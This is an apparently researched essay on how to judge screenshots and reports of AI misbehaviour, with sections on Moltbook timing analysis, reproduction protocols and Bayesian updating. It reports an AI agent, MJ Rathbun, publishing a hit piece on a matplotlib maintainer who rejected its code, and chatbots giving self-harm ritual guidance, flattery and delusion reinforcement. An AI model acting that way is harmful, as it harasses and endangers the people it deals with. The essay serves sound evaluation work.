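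Stewart told Huamani that the site probably held a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics a human had chosen in a prompt. Dhruv Batra, an AI researcher interviewed for *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), pointed out that the effect of a prompt can also spread. When one agent posts about robot consciousness, every agent that reads the post takes it in as input and may write more on the subject without any prompting from its owner.

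The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the skeptics that most of Moltbook was real even if particular posts weren't. He thought more viral posts were more likely to be fake in some sense, and that much of what people had faked was also happening for real elsewhere. The writer Scott Alexander's experience gave this view some support. He asked his own copy of Claude to take part, and its comments were much like the others on the site.

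Mowshowitz's view is compatible with Stewart's findings, because the three most viral screenshots are a poor sample of a site with tens of thousands of posts. Alexander's trial supports the claim that agents write this kind of post when somebody sends them to Moltbook, but not that they would do so otherwise. Mowshowitz also had no measurement to support the word "most". Real agent output could still be false, as one user Mowshowitz quoted discovered when his agent posted about a conversation between them that never took place.

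### What posting times can reveal

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a regular cycle, which Moltbook's instructions set at four hours or more, and then decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which should make its posts less regular.

Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. If an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours, the average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.63, so the coefficient is about 0.16. If another agent's gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours, the average is still 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 6, so the coefficient is 1.5. Li classified agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a coefficient above 1.0 as human-influenced.

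The data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days. Of the 55,932 agents, 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for classification. Among these, 15.3 percent counted as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

Li then looked for the origin of six viral phenomena by finding the earliest post or comment with relevant keywords and classifying its author. Li also compared how common each one was before and after an outage that forced owners to reconnect their agents.

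| Phenomenon | Timing of the earliest author | Fall in its share of content after the outage | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human origin |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human origin |
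| Posts about "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook's own instructions |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Judged by timing alone, three of the six came from irregular accounts and none from a clearly regular one. Li added the anti-human manifestos because they declined so much after the outage, and described the viral stories as "overwhelmingly human-driven". The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. People may have lost interest in a subject after its first week, and the first author to use a keyword may not have written the post in a viral screenshot. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", which an agent could use in almost any discussion.

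Irregular timing also has causes other than human influence, such as an unreliable computer. The outage could have caused some of the irregularity. If an agent posts exactly every four hours for 20 intervals but has one 44-hour gap, its coefficient is about 1.4, which would count as human-influenced. In an earlier version dated February 7, Li used the intervals between all of an author's posts, which would include that gap.

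The paper tries to validate the method using the outage, but it gives conflicting accounts of what happened afterward. One passage reports that human-influenced agents returned first, making up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours. Another attributes a high share of autonomous agents in the days after the restart to their resuming before human operators did. The paper also gives the outage's length as 44 hours, but its detailed start and end times are about 68 hours apart. A start one day later, on February 1, would fit the 44 hours, and the paper gives that date elsewhere.

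In the earlier version, Li also reported that agents with irregular timing posted more promotional content and more often had owners with no followers on X. In the later version, which used more data and a different content measure, neither content nor ownership was significantly linked to timing. The obvious test would use posts known to come from prompted and unprompted agents, but nobody supplied such a set.

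The timing of posts is a useful reason to question an account, but it can't establish who chose the words of a particular post. Even a regular schedule doesn't rule out human influence, because an owner can write "argue that humans are obsolete" into an agent's instructions once and let it post every four hours.

### The agent that attacked a programmer

The case of Scott Shambaugh is different because nobody disputes that the act happened. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to speed up the code. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison (2026) describes the exchange in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a note that takes its title from Shambaugh's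 own account. The case later scored highest in one large collection of AI incidents.

The proposal, the reply and the blog post were all public, so readers didn't need a screenshot, but they did have to be careful with press reports. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* (2026) states that an Ars Technica reporter used AI to produce quotations that Shambaugh had never said, and that the publication admitted it.

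GitHub's activity records gave better evidence of automation than the post's style. They showed the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. A lone person could hardly have done that by hand. But an operator could have sent the agent an instruction at any point, and GitHub would have no record of it. Shambaugh also looked for clues in the times of day, but concluded that the pattern probably reflected the American users the agent was replying to.

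The agent's own statements didn't help identify its operator. In one comment it wrote that its operator had told it not to waste effort on arguments, but it also said that it had deployed itself and given itself that advice. Shambaugh rightly put little weight on this. He asked the real operator to come forward and prove control of the agent by sending him a unique key, then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a good test for any anonymous claim of ownership, because an impostor can't pass it without access to one of those accounts.

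The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The statement appeared on the agent's blog, which showed that its author could publish there. According to Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward* (2026), the operator claimed to have sent mostly short messages, such as "respond how you want", and not to have read the attack before it appeared. One line in the statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", probably lacks a "not", since it sits between two denials.

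The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, a file of standing instructions about its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI bully it, and not to be "an asshole". It contained no order to attack anyone and none of the elaborate trickery people use to get around a model's safety training. If the file is genuine, it makes the attack easier to explain, because the agent had instructions to push back when it thought it was right.

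The disclosure left several things open:

- Nobody outside can confirm that this was the file in use on the day of the attack. The agent had published a matching copy, without the last few lines, but the operator could control that copy too.
- The file invited the agent to edit it. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had appeared, so a human or the agent may have written them.
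- The operator released no complete log of messages to the agent, so the claim that nobody ordered the attack depends on the operator's word.

Shambaugh estimated, by judgment rather than calculation, a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. He cited the speed of the research and writing, the factual errors typical of AI, and the later apology as evidence of autonomy. He also noted reasons for doubt: the operator was anonymous, had waited six days to come forward, and might have wanted attention. He supported the 5 percent with an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54 percent of Moltbook's activity, but this misreads Li. The 54 percent is the share of classifiable accounts with irregular timing, and most of those could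 still be agents that somebody prompted.

An agent's exact degree of autonomy matters a great deal to a claim about how a model behaves. An agent that attacks a critic on command shows that the model will obey a harmful order, while one that does so after being given only a rude personality file shows that the model may cause harm without an order. Shambaugh argues that the distinction matters little to the public, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous whether or not a person orders it, and that is fair from the victim's side.

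The dated versions of SOUL.md and the full log of the agent's sessions are the records most likely to show which of these possibilities is true. They would probably be on the operator's machine, where the operator could alter them. The companies that supplied the models may have logs that the operator can't alter. But the operator had switched between several models from different providers, so no single company's logs would cover everything, and the public record doesn't establish which model wrote the attack.

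## Trying to reproduce the output

Most screenshots show a chatbot's reply rather than an action by an agent, and an investigator can test a reply by sending the same messages to the same chatbot. Journalists often try this once or twice and report whether they got the same answer. A small, planned experiment is better because a chatbot's wording depends partly on chance.

### A protocol for repeated runs

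An investigator testing Ines's screenshot of Harrow could work through these steps:

1. Write down the poster's conditions and copy them: the product, plan, model version, device, country, language, and settings such as web search. Country matters because companies release features at different times. In May 2024, a tester in London might have seen no AI Overviews, because Google had only just launched them in the United States.
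2. Define a match before the first run. Here it could be "a reply that tells the user to stop taking heart medicine and nowhere tells them to see a doctor". Two people should classify the replies separately, ideally without knowing which setup produced them.
3. Fix the number of runs, for example 50 in each setup and 10 for each paraphrase.
4. Begin with a fresh account that has no memory, custom instructions or connected apps, and open a new chat for every run. Send the poster's exact wording, typing errors included, with the original attachments. OpenAI objected to Full Fact's tests partly because some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files.
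5. Repeat the runs with the context that the poster reported. Enter the same custom instructions, save the same memories and send the earlier messages in order. Harrow's answers to those messages will vary, but the tester should still send the next message unchanged, since improvising would create a different test.
6. Try the paraphrases, such as "Is it OK if I quit my heart tablets?", to find out whether the fault depends on one phrase.
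7. Keep every run, including refusals and error messages, with the time, the account and the full reply. Publish the totals beside any striking example.

If only the runs with Dr. Crane's instructions produce matches, the reply in the screenshot is very likely authentic, and the instructions very likely steered it.

Replaying a half-hour conversation 50 times is slow, so a tester may prefer to replay it once and regenerate the last reply 49 times. But all 50 replies then depend on one version of the earlier chat, which may have been unusually mild or harsh. Replaying the conversation five times and generating ten final replies from each replay is a reasonable compromise.

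Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, took many of the same precautions when they tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They opened new accounts, kept to one plan per company, turned off memory, and sent everything from the same network. They asked each question five times, rotating among the accounts and using a new chat in a clean browser each time. They couldn't turn off Gemini's web search, so they added an instruction not to use it. An investigator who needs to keep the poster's exact wording couldn't do that. Five runs per question were suitable for a study that averaged over hundreds of questions, but they are far too few for judging a single reply.

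### How little a failed attempt proves

Suppose Harrow gives the reply with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no match in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a complete failure at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 50 runs produces the reply, the investigator can rule out rates above about 5.8 percent with reasonable confidence, but not lower ones. If Harrow gave the reply 5.8 percent of the time, 50 runs would all miss it only 5 percent of the time, and at higher rates even less often. For 300 runs, the limit falls to about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates the limit, giving 6 percent for 50 runs and 1 percent for 300.

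The same formula gives the chance that a real behavior will show up at least once:

| True rate of the reply | In 10 runs | In 50 runs | In 300 runs | In 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 39% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |

If Harrow gives a reply once in 1,000 times, there is only about a 5 percent chance of seeing it in 50 runs. A failed attempt is therefore almost as likely when the screenshot is genuine as when it is fake, so it is only weak evidence of a fake. A rate this low can still matter, because if a million people asked Harrow about their heart pills, about 1,000 of them would get the bad advice.

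Searching for such a rare reply is slow. Wang and colleagues sent only 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the companies' websites, and at that pace 3,000 runs would take 60 hours. Most investigators will have to stop much earlier and report an upper limit on how often the reply occurs, as in "We asked 50 times and got no such reply, so Harrow probably gives it less than 6 percent of the time under these conditions."

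A rate estimated from a few matches is also imprecise. Three matches in 50 runs is 6 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 1 to 17 percent. Three matches are enough to show that Harrow can produce the reply, but not that it does so more often than a chatbot with two matches in 50 runs.

All of these figures assume that every run has the same chance of a match, which may not be true if the company is running an experiment. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of its product to different users and compares the results. Suppose 10 percent of accounts get an experimental version of Harrow that gives the dangerous reply 20 percent of the time, while the ordinary version never gives it. The average rate is 2 percent, and 50 independent runs at that rate would miss the reply about 36 percent of the time. But 50 runs from one account would miss it about 90 percent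 of the time, because the account probably has the ordinary version. Ten runs from each of five accounts would reduce that to about 63 percent. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their matching accounts and shared network couldn't rule out hidden experiments of this kind.

### Updates and blocks after the post spreads

A reproduction tests the current chatbot, which the company may have changed since the screenshot was taken. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* describes how much a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. It compares two sets of 20-turn conversations with the API version of GPT-5, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and reinforcement of delusions, as helpful behavior, such as pushing back. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

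The comparison used only 14 opening messages, and the August results came from an existing benchmark, so differences in procedure might explain some of the reversal. However, GPT-4o went through the same two rounds of testing and behaved about the same in both, so a change in GPT-5 is the more likely explanation. Someone who tried in October to reproduce a bad reply from August could easily have failed and wrongly suspected the person who posted it.

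Companies are especially likely to change a product after an embarrassing post. In January 2024, an Instagram user shared a video in which Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, answered a question about what "they" were spraying in the sky by listing tiny plastics, aluminum and barium. The answer echoed the chemtrails conspiracy theory, which holds that the trails behind aircraft contain chemicals released on purpose. Lead Stories' *Video with Alexa Answer Is Not Proof of Chemtrails Conspiracy Theory* (2024) reports that its staff asked the same question two days after the post and Alexa answered, "Sorry, I don't know that one."

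An Amazon spokesperson confirmed that the answer in the video was authentic and said the company had quickly fixed the error after learning of it earlier that week. The failed attempt therefore supported Amazon's claim of a fix and was no evidence against the video, though without Amazon's statement a reader might have concluded that the video was faked. Other recordings of the question were also online, some with different voices, and they should have counted for more than one failed attempt made after the video had spread.

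AFP Fact Check, part of the news agency Agence France-Presse, also failed to reproduce a chatbot conversation about chemtrails. Without a confirmation like Amazon's, such a failure shows only that the chatbot didn't repeat the answer during the test. The conversation could be fake, rare or steered by hidden context, or the chatbot may have been fixed since. A fact-checker can still reject the conspiracy theory, because even an authentic chatbot answer isn't evidence of what aircraft release.

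A block can also be so narrow that a small change of wording gets around it. In May 2024, while people were arguing about which AI Overviews were real, Avram Piltch tried to repeat some of the reported errors for Tom's Hardware's *17 cringe-worthy Google AI answers demonstrate the problem with training*. He warned readers that they might not get the same results, because Google was manually blocking the most controversial queries and the answers varied at random. His own attempts had mixed results:

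| Reported error | What happened when Piltch tried it | What the result supported |
|---|---|---|
| Glue in pizza sauce | He got the advice, including the amount of glue | The error was real and Google had not yet removed it |
| A rock a day | No AI answer until he changed "eat" to "consume" | The error was real; a block on the first wording was possible |
| Barack Obama as a Muslim president | No success until he changed "presidents" to "heads of state" | The same |
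| Benefits of tobacco for "tweens" | No success, though a query about tobacco in general listed benefits | A related fault existed; the particular screenshot remained unconfirmed |

The successes are good evidence because Piltch took the screenshots himself and the glue recipe is too odd to match by chance. They don't show how often Google gave these answers, since he didn't report how many times he tried each query. They also can't prove that Google had blocked the original wordings. Suppose half of all searches about eating rocks produced an AI Overview, regardless of wording. A tester who tried each wording once would then get nothing for "eat" and an answer for "consume" a quarter of the time by chance. Trying both wordings 20 times each, in alternation, would distinguish a block from chance. Copying the original query exactly would also help. The article prints Piltch's first query about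 rocks without the word "I", which may be only a misprint.

An answer can improve even if the company does nothing, because many chatbots search the web. Full Fact asked chatbots neutral questions about false claims just before publishing its fact-checks, then asked again afterward. Several models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real corrected their answers once the fact-check was online. Grok initially attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After publication, it dropped the quotation but denied that he was the mayor. Once a screenshot has attracted news coverage, a chatbot asked the same question may find articles about the mistake.

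Investigators should therefore run their first tests as soon as they find the post, before asking the company for comment. If a test reproduces the reply on Monday, the company receives the question on Tuesday, and the same test no longer produces the reply on Wednesday, the dated runs are evidence of both the fault and the fix. If the first test comes a month later, an older model version may still be available through the API, although testing there creates another problem.

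### Why the API is not a substitute for the app

A tester who has too few runs can easily send a question 3,000 times through the API, but the results may not hold for the app. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent the same questions to seven chatbot systems through the companies' websites and through the closest matching API versions. On average, the API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher and were slightly more consistent from run to run.

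One of the tests measured sycophancy with pairs of stories about a personal conflict. The second story in each pair reversed who was in the wrong, and a model counted as sycophantic if it sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on this test through the API than on Claude's website. Someone who saw a screenshot of Claude flattering a user on the website and tried to reproduce it through the API could have badly underestimated the problem.

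Copying the app's settings didn't close the gap. Wang and colleagues added system prompts circulated online, which may have been incomplete or out of date, and the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness and reasoning settings didn't reliably help either. The researchers couldn't confirm that each website used exactly the same model as the API, so a difference between models may account for some of the gap.

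The direction of the difference also varies. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and found less hostility through the API, though a model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how it will treat a user. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) reports that researchers have hardly tested whether apps and APIs give meaningfully different answers to the same health questions. An investigator therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results, and for a question like the one about heart pills, can't be sure whether the app or the API is safer.

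The API is still useful for finding rare replies and testing many paraphrases. The investigator can then try the most revealing paraphrases by hand in the app and report the two sets of results separately. Wang and colleagues caution that automating the app may break the company's terms of service.

### When a successful match misleads

A matching reply removes much of the doubt about whether a chatbot could have written the text, but it can give a false impression of how easily the reply appears. A man told The Atlantic that he had asked ChatGPT about an ancient god mentioned in a television show, and that the conversation had led to a ritual offering with alarming results. The Atlantic's *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025) reports that a journalist and two colleagues then had very similar conversations in separate chats, using both free and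 paid versions. In each case ChatGPT gave guidance on self-harm as part of a ritual.

This was a strong reproduction in some respects. Three people started with neutral questions and got similar results, so the fault wasn't limited to the man's account. When the journalist asked directly for instructions on self-harm, ChatGPT gave a crisis hotline instead. A tester who checked the man's story by asking only that question would have wrongly concluded that the safeguards worked.

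The reproduction supported a claim that ChatGPT could move from a question about mythology to dangerous guidance, but it did not establish how often that happened. The article doesn't report how many attempts failed, and it says that very few queries were likely to lead to such guidance so easily. The journalists knew what they were looking for and steered the conversation toward it with their follow-up questions, which a user who was just curious might not do. To estimate the rate, they could have written all the questions in advance and sent them in the same order in 50 new chats.

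A tester can also get a match just by trying many times. Someone who tries 300 times will probably get a reply that has only a 1-in-100 chance of appearing on each attempt. A post captioned "I got it too" would then be true, but readers would assume it had taken one or two attempts.

Searching through many wordings has a similar effect. Suppose a tester tries 20 paraphrases 50 times each, and Harrow gives the bad reply 2 percent of the time regardless of wording. There is about a 30 percent chance that at least one paraphrase will produce four or more matches, a rate of at least 8 percent. If the tester reports only that paraphrase, the rate will look at least four times too high, and the wording will seem to be responsible. The tester can correct for this by running the chosen paraphrase again, with the number of runs fixed beforehand, and using only the second result.

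A tester may also introduce the fault by asking a leading question. Piltch found that asking Google for the "health benefits of" something could produce a list of benefits even when the evidence for them was doubtful. Such queries are good for finding weaknesses, but if the poster asked "Is tobacco safe?" and the tester asks for the health benefits of tobacco, a matching answer confirms very little about the poster's screenshot.

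A viral post can contaminate later tests. A chatbot with web search may find the disputed reply in a news article and repeat it, and a tester may mistake the quotation for an independent match. Turning off web search for some runs can help, if the poster's version didn't depend on it, as can opening any sources the chatbot lists to check whether they include the screenshot.

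## How far one screenshot should change a belief

A few weeks after Ines's post, a man named Oskar shares a screenshot in which Harrow tells him to stop taking his heart pills. "It does this all the time," he writes. Before seeing the post, a reader thought there was a 10 percent chance that Harrow often gives such advice to people who ask in earnest. The reader now needs to update that estimate.

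The standard way to work one out is Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory. It is simplest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 10 percent belief means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A failed attempt to reproduce the reply usually has a ratio below 1.

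### From 10 percent to 22 percent

The evidence in this case is that a screenshot like Oskar's reached the reader. That is a weaker fact than "Harrow wrote these words to a worried patient", because such a screenshot could have reached the reader even if Harrow hadn't.

Suppose a genuine, unsteered screenshot has a 0.9 chance of reaching the reader if Harrow has the tendency and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't, since even a careful chatbot slips occasionally and people share the slips. Suppose also that a fake or steered screenshot has a 0.3 chance of reaching the reader whether or not Harrow has the tendency, because forgers and novelists can produce one in either case. These numbers, like those in the later calculations, are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

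If the two kinds arrive independently, the chance that at least one reaches the reader is 1 minus the chance that neither does:

- If Harrow has the tendency: 1 − (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.93
- If it doesn't: 1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.37

The likelihood ratio is 0.93 divided by 0.37, or about 2.5. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 2.5:9, so the reader's belief rises from 10 to about 22 percent. The claim is still probably false, but the reader has good reason to look further.

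Now suppose Oskar supplies a shared link to the whole chat and shows his settings on a video call. These checks catch most fakes and most steered outputs, so the chance that a fake or steered screenshot reaches the reader and passes falls from 0.3 to 0.05. If every genuine, unsteered screenshot still passes, the two probabilities become 0.905 and 0.145, which makes the ratio about 6.2 and the belief about 41 percent.

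Even perfect checks would raise the ratio only to 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1) and the belief to 50 percent. They would rule out forgery and hidden instructions, but doubt would remain because Harrow might rarely do this and the reader might have happened to see one of the rare cases.

### Changing the inputs

Someone else might reasonably choose different numbers. The table changes one input at a time and repeats the calculation with and without the checks.

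| Input changed | Ratio without checks | Ratio with checks | Belief without checks | Belief with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 6.2 | 22% | 41% |
| Without the tendency, a genuine screenshot arrives with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 14% | 16% |
| Without the tendency, it arrives with probability 0.01 | 3.0 | 15 | 25% | 63% |
| With the tendency, it arrives with probability 0.3 instead of 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 13% | 20% |
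| The reader starts at 1% | 2.5 | 6.2 | 2.5% | 6% |
| The reader starts at 50% | 2.5 | 6.2 | 72% | 86% |

Checking helps least in the second row, where people are so eager to share Harrow's slips that a genuine screenshot has a 50% chance of reaching the reader even if Harrow lacks the tendency. Proving that Oskar's screenshot is genuine therefore adds very little. Checking helps most in the third row, where a genuine screenshot would hardly ever arrive unless Harrow had the tendency, so forgery and steering were the main alternative explanations.

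The figure of 0.9 is easy to set too high, and readers can test their choice by imagining that no screenshot had arrived. Under the original inputs, the chance of that is 0.07 if Harrow has the tendency and 0.63 if it doesn't, so the lack of a screenshot should have cut the reader's belief from 10 percent to about 1 percent. A reader who wouldn't have lowered their belief nearly that much doesn't believe the 0.9, and the fourth row may be closer to the truth.

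The chance of a fake might also depend on whether the fault is real. A real fault could inspire imitations, and if that raised the chance of a fake to 0.5 when Harrow has the tendency, the ratio would rise only from 2.5 to 2.6. If forgers were instead more active when there was no real fault to show, and the chance of a fake was 0.5 when Harrow lacks the tendency, the ratio would fall to 1.7.

### The worst of many tries

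Regeneration weakens a screenshot as evidence even when the reply is authentic and nothing hidden steered it. Harrow might give the bad reply 5 percent of the time, which would be a serious and common fault, or only 0.1 percent of the time. If a poster asks once and gets the bad reply, that result is 50 times more probable at the higher rate.

If the poster asks n times and shows only the worst answer, the relevant probability is the chance of at least one bad reply, 1 − (1 − rate)ⁿ.

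| Number of tries | Chance of a bad reply to post, at 5% | The same, at 0.1% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 40 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |

A few regenerations barely weaken a screenshot as evidence. With three tries the ratio is still about 48, so Oskar would lose almost nothing by admitting to two regenerations, and a reader shouldn't dismiss his screenshot because of them. But after 1,000 tries, the screenshot is nearly useless for telling the two rates apart.

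An honest count of the other replies can change the conclusion. Suppose Oskar tried 100 times and reports exactly one bad reply. If the rate of bad replies is 5 percent, he would expect about five, and the chance of getting just one is about 3 percent. If the rate is 0.1 percent, that chance is about 9 percent. The screenshot favored the higher rate by 10 to 1 when the reader knew only that it was the worst of 100, but with the count it favors the lower rate by almost 3 to 1.

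Readers seldom know how many times someone tried. Persistent people produce far more than their share of bad replies, so assuming one try can mislead readers even though most people presumably ask once. If nine posters in ten ask once and the tenth asks 100 times, the ratio is about 14, much closer to the figure for 100 tries than to the figure for one. At the lower rate, the persistent tenth would produce about 91 percent of the bad replies that anyone could post.

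### The exhibits in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

A dispute about the number of tries arose in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in late 2023. The Times supported its complaint with examples in which GPT-4 produced long passages of its articles almost word for word. According to OpenAI's motion to dismiss, reposted on HackerNoon as *NYT Hired Hackers to Game ChatGPT Into Giving Evidence*, one exhibit contains 100 of these examples, each with several paragraphs of Times content.

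OpenAI did not deny that its model could produce such text. It argued that the New York Times had exploited a bug and tried tens of thousands of times, according to Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results* (2024). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) reports that the motion called the results "highly anomalous" and accused the Times of paying someone to hack OpenAI's products. OpenAI had already accused the Times of cherry-picking examples and manipulating prompts. It also complained that the Times hadn't disclosed the parameters it used, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles*.

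The Times replied in March 2024 that the opening words or sentences of an article were enough to make the model produce the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). This disputes the word "hack" more than the number of attempts, since someone can enter a short, simple prompt 20,000 times.

How much the number of attempts matters depends on the claim, and it matters little if the claim is that GPT-4 had memorized the articles. A model that had never learned an article could produce it only by guessing. If it guessed each next word correctly 80 percent of the time, which is very generous, its chance of getting 100 words in a row would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 5 billion. Someone who tried 20,000 times would have only about a 1 in 250,000 chance of seeing it happen once. The exhibit contained 100 such passages, most of them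 presumably longer than 100 words. Even allowing for a few wrong words in each, guessing would still be an implausible explanation, so the passages are strong evidence of memorization however many attempts they took, provided the prompts didn't already contain the text that came back.

The number of attempts matters a great deal if the claim is that ordinary users get Times articles this way. OpenAI argued in its motion that people can't normally use ChatGPT to "serve up Times articles at will". If 20,000 attempts produced 100 examples, the success rate was 0.5 percent, and that was for someone deliberately looking for copied text. But the total could also include thousands of early attempts with prompts that never worked, followed by a prompt that worked nearly every time. OpenAI's phrase "tens of thousands of attempts" is consistent with both possibilities.

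Neither side's public statements included a log showing each prompt, the settings, how many times the Times's testers used it and how many times it succeeded. Readers could have learned far more about frequency from such a log than from either the 100 chosen examples or OpenAI's total. OpenAI was an interested party, and its total came from a legal brief, so readers had reason to treat the number as an allegation.

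Many tries weaken a screenshot as evidence only to the extent that chance could have produced the reply. If someone keeps asking, Harrow will eventually give a short "Yes" by chance, but not several paragraphs of a particular newspaper article.

### One screenshot from 100 million conversations

Oskar may have asked Harrow only once, but the reader saw his post because the reply was alarming enough for him to share and for others to pass on. This selection has much the same effect as regenerating a reply many times, except that the attempts are spread across millions of people, who may each try only once.

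Suppose there have been 100 million relevant conversations with Harrow, and each bad reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the reader as a screenshot. The average number of screenshots reaching the reader is then 100,000 times the rate of bad replies. If that average is m, the chance of seeing at least one is about 1 − e⁻ᵐ, where e is about 2.718.

| Rate of bad replies | Bad replies in 100 million conversations | Average number reaching the reader | Chance of seeing at least one |
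|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5,000,000 | 5,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |

The first two rows use the 5 percent and 0.1 percent rates from the regeneration example. If one person asked once, the bad reply is 50 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. If the reader knows only that at least one screenshot has surfaced from 100 million conversations, that ratio is 1, because a screenshot was practically certain to surface at either rate.

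A screenshot is evidence against very low rates of misbehavior. With these inputs, it is about ten times more probable at a rate of 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 1 million, and about 100 times more probable than at 1 in 10 million. So it helps separate rates well above 1 in 100,000 from rates well below it, but it can't separate two rates that are both far above that level.

The dividing line depends on the number of conversations. Suppose a small company's chatbot has had only 10,000 relevant conversations, and each failure still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the reader. The reader then has about a 39 percent chance of seeing a screenshot of a failure if the chatbot fails 5 percent of the time, and about a 1 percent chance if it fails 0.1 percent of the time. A screenshot is therefore about 40 times as likely at the higher failure rate. An authentic failure from a little-used chatbot should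 worry a reader more about that chatbot's general quality than the same failure from ChatGPT, even though far fewer people are at risk.

How far one screenshot should change a belief also depends on how striking the failure is. A death threat might have a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the reader, so one screenshot could surface even if the rate of such threats were about 1 in 10 million. People rarely share a bus timetable that is wrong by four minutes. If such an error has a 1 in 1 million chance of reaching the reader, a screenshot of one becomes likely only when the error rate is around 1 in 100. So, provided that nobody went looking for examples, a screenshot of a dull failure is better evidence that the fault is common than a screenshot of a shocking failure.

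How the reader came across the failure matters for the same reason. These three cases compare the same rates, 5 percent and 0.1 percent:

| How the reader learned of the failure | Assumption | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| It happened in the reader's own chat | One try | 50 |
| A friend mentioned it | The reader's friends have had 2,000 relevant conversations and mention 1 failure in 10 | 5.5 |
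| It appeared in a public feed | 100 million conversations; 1 failure in 1,000 reaches the reader | 1 |

People are often right to trust a friend's experience over a viral post, even if the friend is no more honest than the stranger who posted it. Rare events seldom happen within a group as small as one's friends.

### "This can happen" and "this is common"

If a screenshot is confirmed and the user didn't steer the chatbot into the behavior, it is good evidence that the chatbot can fail in that way. If a company claims that its chatbot never threatens anyone, one authentic threat disproves the claim, even if the chatbot also gave many polite replies that nobody posted.

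Saying that a chatbot can fail in a particular way is not very informative, because a language model gives almost every possible sentence some tiny probability. A screenshot directly supports a more useful claim, that the failure happens in practice at the scale on which people use the product.

After a link and a check of his settings, an accurate caption for Oskar's screenshot would be "Harrow told a user to stop taking his heart pills." The screenshot doesn't support "Harrow tells heart patients to quit their medicine", which describes a habit. That claim would also require the number of similar conversations in which Harrow behaved well, which Oskar can't supply.

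A company that calls a failure "extremely rare", or "isolated" as Google did after Gemini's threat to Reddy, needs the same denominator to support that claim. Readers have no more reason to accept an unsupported low rate than an unsupported high one.

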